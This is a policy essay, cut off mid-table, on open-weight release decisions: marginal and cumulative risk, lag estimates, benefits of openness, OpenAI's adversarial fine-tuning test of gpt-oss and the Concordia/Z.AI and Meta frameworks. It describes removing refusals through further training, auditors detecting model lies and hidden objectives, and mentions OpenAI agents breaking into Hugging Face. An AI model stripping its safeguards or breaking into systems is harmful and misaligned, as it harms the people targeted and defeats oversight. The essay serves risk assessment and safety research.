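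Of the thirteen organisations that had published a safety framework by October 2025, Williams and colleagues found at least six whose frameworks referred to marginal risk relative to competitors' models: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. OpenAI, for example, allowed itself to relax its safeguards if a rival released a comparably dangerous model with weaker ones, provided that doing so did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, that it said so publicly and that it stayed more protective than the rival. Meta counted a model as critical only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without that particular model. Taken literally, this means a model with a close substitute could hardly ever count as critical, however dangerous both were.

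Williams and colleagues think a second dangerous model probably adds to the risk from the first. The total risk of misuse would stay the same only if criminals knew about the first model, could easily switch to it, and gained nothing from using both. They consider the last condition unlikely, because models have different strengths. A second model can also add to the harm from accidents. If both models give the same harmful medical advice, the second harms additional people. Williams and colleagues were writing about relaxed safeguards, but the same conditions apply to a developer who defends publishing weights by arguing that something similar is already public.

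### How long until someone else publishes it?

Measurements of how far open-weight models trail closed ones can replace the invented five months. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published one for cyberattacks in July 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from a lag of 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025.

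AISI gave each model 70 short tasks, ranging from problems for a technically minded beginner to problems for an expert with over ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on these as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February, a lag of four months. AISI also tested the models on simulated computer networks. In one of them, a complete attack took 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far there as Opus 4.5 from November 2025, a lag of seven months. AISI treats this second result as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks, and none of the networks had active defenders.

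In independent tests, CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on cyber tasks. In overall ability, GLM-5.2 matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of six months. It scored 21.4% on the V8 flaws, well below OpenAI's GPT-5.5 (40.7%) and Anthropic's Mythos Preview (57.2%), the two closed models that accounted for a large jump in cyber ability in April 2026. AISI cautions that its estimate does not predict how soon open-weight models will make the same jump.

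If the developer in the invented example were at the closed frontier, a lag of 4 to 7 months would mean 0.13 to 0.23 extra successful attacks, compared with 0.2 to 0.33 for the earlier lag of 6 to 10 months. The marginal risk of publishing shrinks with the lag, even though the model is no less dangerous. AISI points out that the lag also gives defenders time to strengthen their systems with the best closed models before attackers have the same abilities without safeguards. Defenders would lose that time if a company published its best weights immediately.

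A developer such as Z.AI, whose models already trail the frontier, needs to know how far its model is ahead of the best one that people can already download, rather than how far it lags behind closed models. When Z.AI released GLM-5.2, DeepSeek's V4-Pro had been public for about two months. CAISI scored the two models similarly in science and software, and GLM-5.2 was slightly ahead in AISI's short cyber tasks. The difference was larger on the 32-step attack, where V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a closed model that was not at the frontier even when it came out. By this comparison, most of the cyber risk that GLM-5.2 added was in long attacks that a model carries out on its own.

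A cheaper model can add risk even if it is no better than its predecessors, because attackers can afford more attempts. AISI estimated that one long run on the simulated networks cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro.

The lag depends on what developers decide to publish. If Z.AI had kept GLM-5.2 to itself, the strongest open-weight model AISI tested would have been V4-Pro, which matched Opus 4.5 on the short tasks. In June 2026 the public would have been about seven months behind the frontier on those tasks instead of four. Publishing training methods can also shorten the lag by helping others catch up.

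This makes the argument that someone else will publish soon partly self-fulfilling. If every developer expects a rival to release an equivalent model in five months, each can count only five months of harm against its own release, and releasing the model then confirms what the others expected. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes a similar trap, in which each company behaves recklessly partly because it expects its competitors to. A developer can guard against this by asking what evidence it has that a particular rival is close to having an equivalent model and intends to publish it, and by repeating the calculation with a much longer lag.

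### Small steps add up

Successive releases can add up to a dangerous result even if developers estimate the marginal risk of each one correctly. Suppose that attackers make 20 attempts a year, each with a 1% chance of success, and that ten models then come out one after another, each raising that chance by half a percentage point. Each release adds only 0.1 successful attacks a year, which its developer might reasonably find acceptable. Together, the ten releases raise the chance of success to 6% and the number of successful attacks from 0.2 a year to 1.2.

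The main objection to judging releases by marginal risk is that the increases from successive releases can compound into a substantial rise in total risk, even if each appears acceptable, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns. The rise is hard to see because each new model becomes part of the baseline for the next. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls this a "boiling frog" dynamic. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) goes further and argues that developers must not base an open-weight release on a comparison with earlier ones at all, since this could let risk grow exponentially.

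Williams and colleagues compare the problem to the case of a worker who worked at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two was enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's operator can truthfully claim that the worker would have fallen ill even without exposure at its mine. Courts in some countries would still hold all five operators liable, because accepting that defence from each of them would leave none liable.

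The total can rise more slowly than the sum of the steps because defenders also improve between releases, partly by using the new models themselves. If they reduced the chance of success by 0.3 percentage points after each of the ten releases, it would end at 3% instead of 6%. Assessing each release separately would not show which of these had happened.

The usual reply is to keep estimating marginal risk but also track the total. Nuclear power offers a precedent, because operators often want to make changes to a plant that would each increase the risk of an accident very slightly. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1997) drafted guidance that required both the proposed increases and "their cumulative effect" to be small, and the plant to stay within the commission's overall safety goals.

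For AI, this would mean reporting both the risk each release adds to what is available today and the total risk AI has added since a fixed date, such as the start of 2023. In the example, the sixth developer would report an increase of half a point and a total of three points. Using a fixed date avoids much of the difficulty of measuring absolute risk, because the total is still a difference between two situations. But the total gets harder to estimate over time, as fewer people work without AI.

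Tse and colleagues accept the objection and recommend that developers periodically review whether the cumulative trend in capabilities calls for a different release threshold. But their framework also ties precautions to the closed frontier, which keeps advancing. It calls for the most intensive testing of open-weight models that surpass the frontier, standard testing of those that match it, and lighter measures for those well below it. This concentrates effort on the releases likely to make the most difference, and it suits developers such as Z.AI, which helped write the framework. However, a model that matched the frontier in February 2026 may be well below it a year later and still have the same dangerous abilities, so the periodic review would have to catch any risks the lighter testing missed.

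Tracking the total also raises a problem that nuclear regulators do not have in the same form. A power station has one operator, who can reverse a change or make up for it elsewhere in the plant. AI models come from many developers in several countries, and nobody can recall published weights. Suppose a government sets the limit at three added points and the first six releases use it up. The seventh developer then has to withhold a model that adds no more risk than any of the others did. That developer will find the limit unfair, and withholding the model will not reduce the risk that the first six have already added. Only better defences can do that, so someone has to start building them well before the total reaches the limit.

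## What does openness achieve, and which parts does it need?

An estimate of marginal risk can't show whether a release is worthwhile, because it leaves out the benefits. Supporters of openness claim several kinds of benefit, and each depends on publishing particular artefacts. Publishing only the weights delivers some of these benefits in full and others hardly at all.

| Benefit | What outsiders need | Does it take public weights? |
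|---|---|---|
| Outside scrutiny | Answers to many queries for simple checks; internals, training data and documentation for harder ones | No, if auditors get enough access |
| Safety research | Queries for testing; the ability to read and change the weights for work on how a model functions | Only for some research |
| Reproducible science | The same weights to repeat an experiment; data, training code and settings to repeat the training | In practice yes, since companies retire hosted models |
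| Lower prices and competition | Weights, inference code and a licence that allows commercial use | Yes |
| Privacy | Weights and inference code that run on the user's own machines | No, a private copy under contract would do |
| Neglected languages | Weights to fine-tune, and text or speech in the language | Usually, unless the developer offers fine-tuning |
| Wider distribution of power | Weights, computing power, data and a say in decisions | Yes, but they are not enough |

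### Scrutiny and safety research

How much access an auditor needs depends on what the audit is checking. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied the auditors' size, how much of a model they could see and how many queries they could make. In one task, the auditors estimated how differently a simple model treated two groups. For all but the smallest auditors, raising the number of queries from 4 to 100 cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while seeing inside the model cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. In another task, the auditors had to detect a developer who cheated by substituting the model's answer to a different question. Auditors who saw only the model's yes-or-no predictions did no better than chance, however many queries they made.

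The third task was to detect lies by four open-weight language models, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. Auditors with 3,000 transcripts but no access to the model's internals scored 0.90. Auditors with access to one internal layer scored 0.92 with only 100 transcripts and 0.98 with 3,000. But even auditors with full access averaged 0.67 on kinds of lies they had not trained on, so this is not yet a dependable way to detect lies.

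Answering some questions also requires the training data. Goyal and colleagues cite an earlier contest in which a team with a model's weights and training data uncovered its hidden objective, while a team limited to an API did not. Kapoor and colleagues explain that researchers have to compare a model with its training data to find out whether it amplifies the data's biases. Researchers can also use the data to check whether a model did well on a test because the questions were in its training data.

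Different kinds of safety research also need different levels of access, according to *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023). Researchers can often measure what a model can do just by sending it prompts, but they usually have to fine-tune it to make it follow people's preferences better. Interpretability research, which studies how a model's calculations produce its answers, requires direct access to the model's internals. Public weights also let researchers avoid safety filters that would spoil an experiment. Kapoor and colleagues cite a study that simulated human behaviour, including toxic speech, which most hosted models would have suppressed.

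### Science that others can repeat

Scientists need the same model to repeat an experiment, but companies regularly retire the models they host. If scientists have downloaded the weights, they can keep using the model after the company retires it. Publishing weights is risky because it cannot be undone, but that is also part of why published weights are valuable to science.

Repeating the training is much harder because it takes the dataset, the training code and the settings. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that weights alone aren't enough. *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), by Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, covers sixteen notable open releases. None included the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Mozilla also describes a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and published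 its weights, data and training code.

Model weights can be hard to use on their own. *The Responsible Foundation Model Development Cheatsheet* (Longpre, Biderman and colleagues, 2024) found that developers often released weights with little support. It recommends adding documentation and easy-to-run code for training, evaluation and inference.

### Price, privacy and neglected languages

Any hosting company can run a published model, so hosts compete on price and can't charge much for the model itself. Frank Nagle of MIT and Daniel Yue of Georgia Tech studied OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many models, from May to September 2025. A million tokens cost an average of 23 cents from open models and $1.86 from closed ones, as Eastwood reports in *AI open models have benefits. So why aren’t they more widely used?* Open models scored about 90% as well as closed ones on standard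 tests.

Nagle and Yue estimate that customers worldwide could save about $25 billion a year by switching to an open model wherever one was better and cheaper. They extrapolate from a service that handles about 1% of global spending, and leave out the cost of switching, which can be large for a company that has built its software around one model.

At the time, most customers passed up these savings. Closed models accounted for about 80% of the tokens processed on OpenRouter and nearly 96% of the revenue. Usage has since shifted quickly toward open-weight models. In August 2026, they made up eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, according to Mozilla. Kitson (2026) reports in *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* that they also processed 56% of the tokens that month on a similar service from the software company Vercel.

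Token counts overstate the shift to open models, because customers use these models for large volumes of cheap work and still pay much more for closed ones on critical tasks. *State of AI* (2026) found this pattern in 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic. Large companies have moved more slowly, and several executives said in *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches* (Kulp, 2026) that they were still experimenting.

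The effect on whole economies is much less certain. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes that few studies have measured it, and infers a benefit from research on open-source software. One study predicts that such software will add about 2.2% to national incomes in the long run. The comparison is loose, since a copied program costs almost nothing to run and a large AI model costs a lot. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, points out that cheap open models could also hold back research, because developers may invest less in new models if customers stop paying for closed ones.

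People who want privacy or offline use need a model's weights and inference code, but the developer can keep the training data secret. Someone who runs a model on their own machines sends nothing to its developer, which matters most to hospitals, banks and others with confidential records. Kulp reports that open-weight models are more popular in highly regulated industries. Local models also work offline. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without a signal.

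Adapting a model to a neglected language also takes text or recordings that the model's developer may never have had. In New Zealand, a broadcaster builds speech models for te reo Māori, the Māori language, under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them. Speakers might be less willing to contribute if anyone could take the recordings, so restricting access may help the broadcaster build its models.

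### Open weights and concentrated power

People who have a model's weights can decide for themselves what it should refuse to do, rather than accept the choice a closed model's developer makes for all users. They also depend less on one company. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists fewer single points of failure as a benefit of open weights. This benefit holds only if people use a variety of models. Tse and colleagues warn that when many products are built on a few open models, they all inherit the same flaws.

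Critics object that open weights leave most of the power with those who own computing resources and data. Whoever trains a model makes the most important choices about it, and few organisations can afford to train one. Kapoor and colleagues calculate that training the Llama 2 models would have cost about $6 million at early-2024 rental prices, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of leading models at hundreds of millions. Being able to download a model does not help anyone pay to train a new one. Running a model can also be hard to afford. In a survey of developers by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData, 27% named the cost of infrastructure or computing as a challenge, more than named any other.

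Publication can strengthen the original developer, which can build outsiders' improvements into its products and hire people who already know its tools. Seger and colleagues distinguish four meanings of "democratising" AI: letting more people develop it, use it, profit from it and govern it. They think publishing weights helps development most and governance least, because the public still has no vote on what companies build. A single company usually makes even the decision to publish.

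This criticism limits the claim about power but does not refute it. A small firm that could never train a frontier model can run a published one on rented processors, and the developer can't withdraw it or start charging for it. That gives the firm some bargaining power. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) finds that the competitive pressure falls mainly on the sale of models themselves. Companies that also control the surrounding services, private data and customer relationships are better protected.

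### Can developers provide the benefits without publishing?

Seger and colleagues argue that developers can often provide much of the benefit of openness at less risk. To support outside scrutiny, a developer can give auditors special access or pay members of the public who report safety failures. An early trial of this for ChatGPT drew more than 1,500 submissions for $20,000 in API credits, though few revealed anything that OpenAI's own testers had missed. To support safety research, a developer can offer a research API, which lets approved researchers fine-tune and examine a model more freely than customers can. If researchers need the weights themselves, the developer can vet each recipient and put a unique fingerprint in each copy to help trace a leak.

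People can also benefit from a model they cannot use. A model that designs medicines might also design poisons, so its developer could let only a few approved users run it, and those users could make the resulting medicines available to everyone.

*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) adds that smaller open models can supply many of the benefits of openness. A developer could keep its most capable model closed and publish a weaker one for others to study and build on. Goyal and colleagues' lie-detection experiment partly supports this, since it used models of 24 to 72 billion parameters. However, some behaviour appears only in the largest models, so researchers can't study it in smaller ones.

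These substitutes work much better for allowing scrutiny than for lowering prices. Auditors can do a lot with private access, but if only one company can run the model, other hosts can't compete with it on price.

Private access also depends on who grants it. Seger and colleagues themselves warn that a developer may choose friendly auditors, and that outside researchers may have only "independence by permissions", meaning that they work freely but can study only what the developer permits. Goyal and colleagues give a recent example. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the only outside investigation was by three researchers who spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. Public weights would have let anyone examine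 that model, but investigators would still have needed OpenAI's logs to learn what the agents did.

A developer can also withdraw access, for example by retiring a model halfway through a study. Some research requires access to a model's internals, which an ordinary API does not expose. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) proposes a partial solution in which evaluators could examine the internals through a special API or at the developer's offices, while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Evaluators might still use what they saw to reconstruct parts of the model, so this arrangement needs its own safeguards. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes outside access to model internals, source code and training data as highly limited, and outside access in general as dependent on the developer's discretion.

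An independent body could decide which researchers get access, as Seger and colleagues suggest, and rules could require developers to keep old models available for research. Without such arrangements, a developer that offers audits instead of publication can later narrow or cancel the audits. Publication should be compared with the access outsiders actually get, which is often much less than the alternatives to publication could provide in principle.

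### Comparing benefits with risks

CSET warns that a longer list of benefits than risks does not show that the benefits outweigh the risks, because the items differ in kind. Someone who cares most about national security may oppose a release that someone who cares most about research would welcome, even if they agree on its effects.

A cost-benefit analysis converts everything into money. In the earlier invented example, a release added $2 million a year in expected harm from cyberattacks. Suppose it also saves its users $3 million a year, for a net benefit of $1 million. If a rival will publish an equivalent model in five months, the developer can count only five months of each, or about $0.83 million of harm and $1.25 million of savings. Both have to be discounted because the rival's model would soon bring the same harm and savings anyway. Substitutes can also change the result. If a hosted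 service could provide $2 million of the yearly savings without adding any attacks, publishing the weights would add only $1 million a year in savings for $2 million in harm.

These calculations are least reliable when the worst outcome is rare and enormous. If the release also carried a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $100 billion disaster, that would add $10 million to the expected harm and far outweigh everything else, whereas a 1 in a million chance would add only $100,000 and hardly matter. Nobody can currently estimate such chances well enough to tell these two cases apart.

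A developer can avoid that calculation by setting a risk threshold that applies whatever the benefits. Barrett and colleagues recommend this, citing the US standards agency NIST, which advises that if a system presents catastrophic risks, development and deployment "should cease in a safe manner" until the developer can manage them. Tse and colleagues set red lines for unacceptable outcomes in fields such as cyberattacks and biological threats, with yellow lines as early warnings. They want more cautious triggers for open-weight models because a developer can do little to contain the risk after release.

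Someone still has to decide where to set a threshold, and a very low one would sacrifice a lot of benefit for little safety. A threshold also gives no guidance on models below it. Even for models too weak to be dangerous, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says only that the benefits may outweigh the added risk, depending on how much risk decision-makers will tolerate.

Another method is to choose the least restrictive option that contains the risk. The developer lists the ways it could share each artefact, rules out any that would cross a risk threshold, and picks the most open of the rest. If a model's weights would give attackers too much help but a monitored API would not, the developer could offer the API, let safety researchers examine the internals on its premises, and publish the evaluation code and a smaller model. Most of the scrutiny and research would still be possible,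 but cheap and private use would be limited to what the smaller model could do. This method needs no common unit, though it can be hard to say which of two options is more open. For example, an API for everyone and a download for fifty universities each allow things that the other does not.

The result also depends on which rule applies when the evidence is poor. Barrett and colleagues would start with a closed or restricted release, and publish the weights only after enough time had passed without substantial harm and the developer was confident it could manage the risks. The most capable models would wait longest. Under the opposite rule, a developer would publish unless someone could show a serious risk. The cautious rule is easier to defend for a frontier model's weights, and the permissive rule for a data card.

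## When should model weights be published?

Most frameworks treat the weights of a frontier model as the most sensitive artefact a developer can publish. Anyone who downloads them can run the model the same day, and the developer cannot monitor how they use it. They can also train away the model's built-in refusals. This is the main difference between weights and other artefacts, because it leaves the developer with almost no lasting safeguard.

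A downloaded model keeps its training to refuse harmful requests, but none of the other safeguards on the hosted version. Tse and colleagues therefore argue that the risk remaining after release depends largely on whether this safety training survives further training. At present it usually doesn't, because even a small amount can undo it.

Researchers are looking for safeguards that would still work after a model's weights are published. Some try to embed refusals more deeply or make the model forget dangerous knowledge, but Tse and colleagues report that other researchers have broken the leading versions of these methods with very little effort. Others propose putting certain abilities in a separate module that the developer can withhold, or encrypting the model so that it runs only with permission. Nobody has yet shown that either works at the scale of a frontier model. Filtering dangerous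 material out of the training data seems to hold up better, but developers have to do it before training the model. If any of these methods became reliable, the argument for withholding weights would be much weaker.

Government bodies in the US and the UK have recognised restrictions on frontier weights as one of the strongest safeguards, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, but there is no clear procedure for deciding when to use them. For now, developers mostly make this decision, and they need to know what harm their model could be used to cause.

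### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Developers of open-weight models have often estimated harm by reporting how often the model refuses unsafe requests. This measures the released version, which an attacker can modify. Before deciding whether to publish the weights, a developer can use worst-case testing to measure what the model could do after a skilled adversary has modified it.

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI took the role of an attacker to test gpt-oss-120b, the larger of its two versions. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the test, which assumed an attacker with strong technical skills, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialised data and at least $1 million to spend on computing. This attacker could not build a comparable model from scratch but could do a lot of further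 training on a finished one.

OpenAI researchers first made a version of the model that almost never refused requests, and found that it kept its general abilities. They then trained the model further in biology, with access to a web browser, and separately in hacking, using OpenAI's best internal methods. They left out self-improvement, a third danger that OpenAI tracks, because the model was far from a worrying level in that area. They did not release the altered models, and they published only an outline of the training to avoid helping attackers.

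OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out two questions that the tests had to answer. The first, about the absolute level of danger, was whether an adversary could raise the model to the level OpenAI calls High. In biology, a model is High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The second, about marginal risk, was whether the release would significantly advance what open-weight models can do in biology.

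To answer them, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with three leading open-weight models (DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking) and with o3, a closed OpenAI model. For biology, they used a version of o3 that didn't refuse requests, to represent the most that someone might get from a closed model by tricking it. OpenAI had already rated o3 below High, so an altered gpt-oss that did no better than o3 would probably be below High too.

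Testing only the released version of a model can be misleading. On one biology test, made up of written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, human experts score roughly 20%. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered model scored higher than the experts.

The altered model was weaker on practical laboratory work. A strong expert finds 54% of the errors in a set of laboratory procedures, and the model scored below that even after extra training aimed at this skill. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. On four tests from the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1 with a browser. It generally outscored the other open-weight models, but on most tests at least one of them matched or nearly matched the released version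 of gpt-oss.

In cybersecurity, the extra training hardly helped. Scores on professional-level hacking puzzles rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. None of the models completed an attack on any of five simulated networks without hints. Most failures came from poor time management, trouble with tools or stopping too soon, and had little to do with hacking itself. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 tries at each professional puzzle to solve 75% of them. That many tries might be practical for an attacker searching public code for flaws, but would not be for one trying to stay hidden on a live network.

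OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in either field, and OpenAI published the weights. Wallace and colleagues thought the release might slightly increase what people could do in biology without significantly advancing the frontier.

The test could have overstated or understated the risk of gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues did not give the rival open-weight models the same extra training, so they underestimated what an attacker could already do with those models and made gpt-oss look riskier by comparison. But they also used fairly little training data and simple tools, and an attacker might restore some of the biological knowledge that OpenAI had filtered out. The "worst case" they measured is therefore the worst that one skilled team managed in the time it had. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy*, David Krueger, a professor of machine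 learning, told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that such tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe".

METR (2025), an independent evaluator of AI models, found a further weakness when it reviewed the test design. It made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI counts nine as adopted. OpenAI considered only changes it could make within 14 working days. METR judged that OpenAI had carried out five of the six most urgent ones, such as measuring refusals separately from lack of ability. The sixth was to publish clear criteria for calling a model High. OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but did not share them or explain how it had chosen them. Outsiders can therefore check most of the measurements, but not the thresholds OpenAI compared them with.

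METR's task did not include judging whether OpenAI should release the weights. METR also worked under a non-disclosure agreement that gave OpenAI approval over what METR published, though METR says this did not change its conclusions.

### The Concordia AI and Z.AI framework

Worst-case testing measures what a model can do, which is only one of the four dimensions in the framework by Tse and colleagues of Concordia AI and Z.AI. The others are where people use the model, who might cause harm with it, and how well society can cope.

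The developer first considers the **deployment environment**, which includes the fields people use the model in, the rules they work under and the oversight available. If the developer hosts the model, it can set limits and monitor for problems. Downloaded copies might be used in hospitals, banks or homes, under different laws, and nobody has a full list of these places.

Then comes the **threat source**, meaning whoever or whatever could set off the harm. Besides criminals, this covers faults in the model and mistakes by its users. Tse and colleagues distinguish four types of people by what they can do with weights:

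- Ordinary users leave the weights alone and rely on ready-made tools and published tricks.
- Skilled developers modify a model with public tools on a single machine.
- Professional teams can retrain a whole model and build larger systems around it.
- Well-resourced actors have money, data and computing power comparable to a developer's.

A hosted service can refuse some users, but anyone can download published weights. People also share altered versions, so ordinary users may end up with a model the developer didn't release.

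The third dimension is **enabling capability**, the abilities that make a given harm possible. A developer can test a hosted model as customers use it, with refusals and monitoring in place. For open weights, it has to measure the most that a well-resourced actor could get out of the model, as OpenAI tried to do. Tse and colleagues advise concentrating on bottlenecks, the abilities without which an attack would fail. They cite evidence that removing safeguards increases dangerous abilities more in larger models, so refusals are a less reliable guide to what the largest models can do.

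Finally, **societal resilience** is how well a society can withstand and recover from the harm. If companies repair software flaws quickly, a model that finds them does less damage. In biology, resilience might come from DNA suppliers that check orders for dangerous sequences. Open weights can also improve resilience, because defenders can adapt the model and run it on their own systems, but only if defenders work faster than attackers.

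Tse and colleagues recommend judging the four dimensions together. The first three determine how much risk a release creates, and the fourth, resilience, determines how much of that risk society can absorb. A release crosses the threshold when it creates more risk than society can absorb, so a model that is too dangerous to publish one year might be acceptable the next if defences improve. But published weights reach every country at once, so a developer that judges resilience by the best-defended companies will underestimate the harm to everyone else.

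Thresholds should be lower for open weights for the same reason. In another invented example, 20 attackers each make one attempt a year, and the developer will tolerate 0.2 extra successful attacks a year. If the safeguards on a hosted model stop three-quarters of the attackers from getting help, only five benefit, and the model can raise their chance of success by up to four percentage points (5 × 0.04 = 0.2). If the weights are public, all 20 benefit, and the most the model can add is one percentage point. Tse and colleagues don't quantify the difference, and they accept that thresholds might rise over time if the open-source community proves good at finding and fixing problems.

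Once the developer has judged the risk, it puts the model in one of three zones.

| Zone | When it applies | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The risk is broadly acceptable, even from maliciously altered versions | Publishes the weights with documentation, and follows their effects as well as it can |
| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only with extra protection from the developer and hosting platforms | Releases in stages, admits only vetted users, or offers an API while it considers publication |
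| Red | The model crosses a line for unacceptable harm | Suspends or postpones release and evaluates the model again |

Open and closed models differ most in the yellow zone. The developer of a closed model can respond to a yellow rating by checking identities, filtering requests and watching how people use the model. These measures do not work on downloaded copies, so for an open model a yellow rating mostly means that the developer should not publish the weights yet. If a published model turns out to be red, the developer has to rely on hosting platforms to limit its spread and on everyone else to improve their defences.

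Ratings also go out of date, so Tse and colleagues want developers to test again after any important change to the training data, the training methods, the tools a model can use or how they release it. They leave out the risk of a model escaping human control because they know of no substantial evidence that publishing weights increases this risk.

The zones give developers useful options between publishing and withholding, but no measurement determines which zone a model belongs in. Two developers could run the same tests and reach different ratings because one trusts society's defences more. Each developer also rates its own model, often with a commercial reason to prefer a green rating.

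### Which attackers should a developer plan for?

A developer's assessment of the risk of publishing weights depends heavily on the attacker it imagines, and developers are often vague about this. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy* surveys the safety policies of twelve developers. Magic, a start-up, was unusually specific. It described an attacker as able as a talented computer science undergraduate, with three months and $1 million of computing. Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia described no attacker at all. Others used labels such as "low-skilled" and "well-resourced" without defining them. DeepSeek and MiniMax, two major developers of open-weight models, had largely not published such descriptions, although they have the least control over their models after release.

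The taxonomy describes an attacker by six attributes, each with four or five tiers. The table shows the lowest and highest tiers of each attribute and where the attacker in OpenAI's test falls.

| Attribute | Lowest tier | Highest tier | Attacker assumed by Wallace and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill with AI | Types prompts into existing products | Makes breakthroughs | Can retrain a model (fourth of five tiers) |
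| Knowledge of the harmful field | None | Complete mastery | Enough to collect suitable data |
| Organisation | One person or a handful | An institution of 100 people or more | Not specified |
| Infrastructure | What anyone can get | Large permanent facilities | Strong training infrastructure |
| Money | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million | $1 million to $10 million for computing (fourth of five tiers) |
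| Time | Less than a day | More than six months | Not specified |

How a developer should interpret its results depends on the attacker's resources. Making 367 tries at a puzzle may be realistic for an attacker with a year but impossible for one with a week. Time, money and expertise can also vary independently. A small extremist cell might have little money but plenty of expertise and patience, which a single label such as "low-resource" would hide.

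Writing the profile down before testing also makes it harder to choose a convenient attacker afterwards, and lets others see whether two developers tested against the same kind of attacker. It does not establish which attackers are likely. A developer could fill in all six rows for an amateur with $500 and truthfully report that its model is safe in that amateur's hands. Developers testing a model for open-weight release should include at least one attacker near the top of the table.

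Even a full list of attackers can miss risks created by people who mean no harm. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that heavily retrains a model for its own work and then publishes the new weights, a case OpenAI's test did not cover. The new weights might give attackers abilities they could not have afforded to add themselves.

### Meta's framework and tiered release

Meta has published the weights of capable models for longer than most companies. Its first framework, from February 2025, sorted models into moderate, high and critical risk. Meta would release a moderate-risk model, keep a high-risk one inside the company until it had reduced the risk, and stop developing a critical-risk one.

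The framework also did not commit Meta to publishing its assessments. *Beyond the Binary* points out that Meta published no assessment against the framework when it released its most advanced open-weight models in 2025. Nobody outside the company could tell which category the models fell into or how close they were to the next one.

In April 2026 Meta replaced this with its Advanced AI Scaling Framework. Its descriptions of attackers are more detailed than most, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy*. In biology and chemistry, the framework distinguishes small cells with low or moderate skill from well-resourced groups of highly skilled people. In cybersecurity, it compares a model's findings with those that would take expert teams a month or more. Meta also says its tests should account for competent, motivated adversaries and their money, computing power and access to laboratories.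 This is closer to worst-case testing, though terms such as "moderate skill" still leave Meta plenty of room for interpretation.

*Beyond the Binary*, a July 2025 paper from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, proposes tiered release. The more capable a model, the stronger the evidence of safety its developer would need before sharing it more openly. Developers would publish weights only with credible evidence that they could mitigate the risks, and would restrict access when there was a credible threat of misuse. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, whereas under Meta's first framework a model was releasable unless Meta found that it gave significant help towards a catastrophe.

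The proposal would apply only to advanced models. Among the ten most-downloaded open-weight text models in July 2025, some were about 400 times as large as others, and a rule strict enough for the largest would be pointless for the smallest. The think tank is also right that one company's caution achieves little if another can publish an equally dangerous model with minimal testing. Tiered release would work far better as a shared standard than as a promise by a few companies, but no such standard existed when Z.AI faced the decision in August 2026.

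### GLM-5.3 and Claude Mythos Preview

Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and said it would hold back the weights for about two weeks because of the model's cybersecurity capabilities. Selected security partners would test it first. Baptista and Chen, reporting for Reuters, quote an expert who knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly citing safety as the reason for delaying an open release.

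GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, which CAISI judged to be probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June. All the improvement came from further training, and cyber ability grew faster than Z.AI expected, according to its model card, *GLM-5.3* (2026). The growth can't have been a complete surprise, because Z.AI had deliberately trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as U.S. AI* (2026) reports.

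The model card compares GLM-5.3 with its predecessor and with two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: finding known flaws | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
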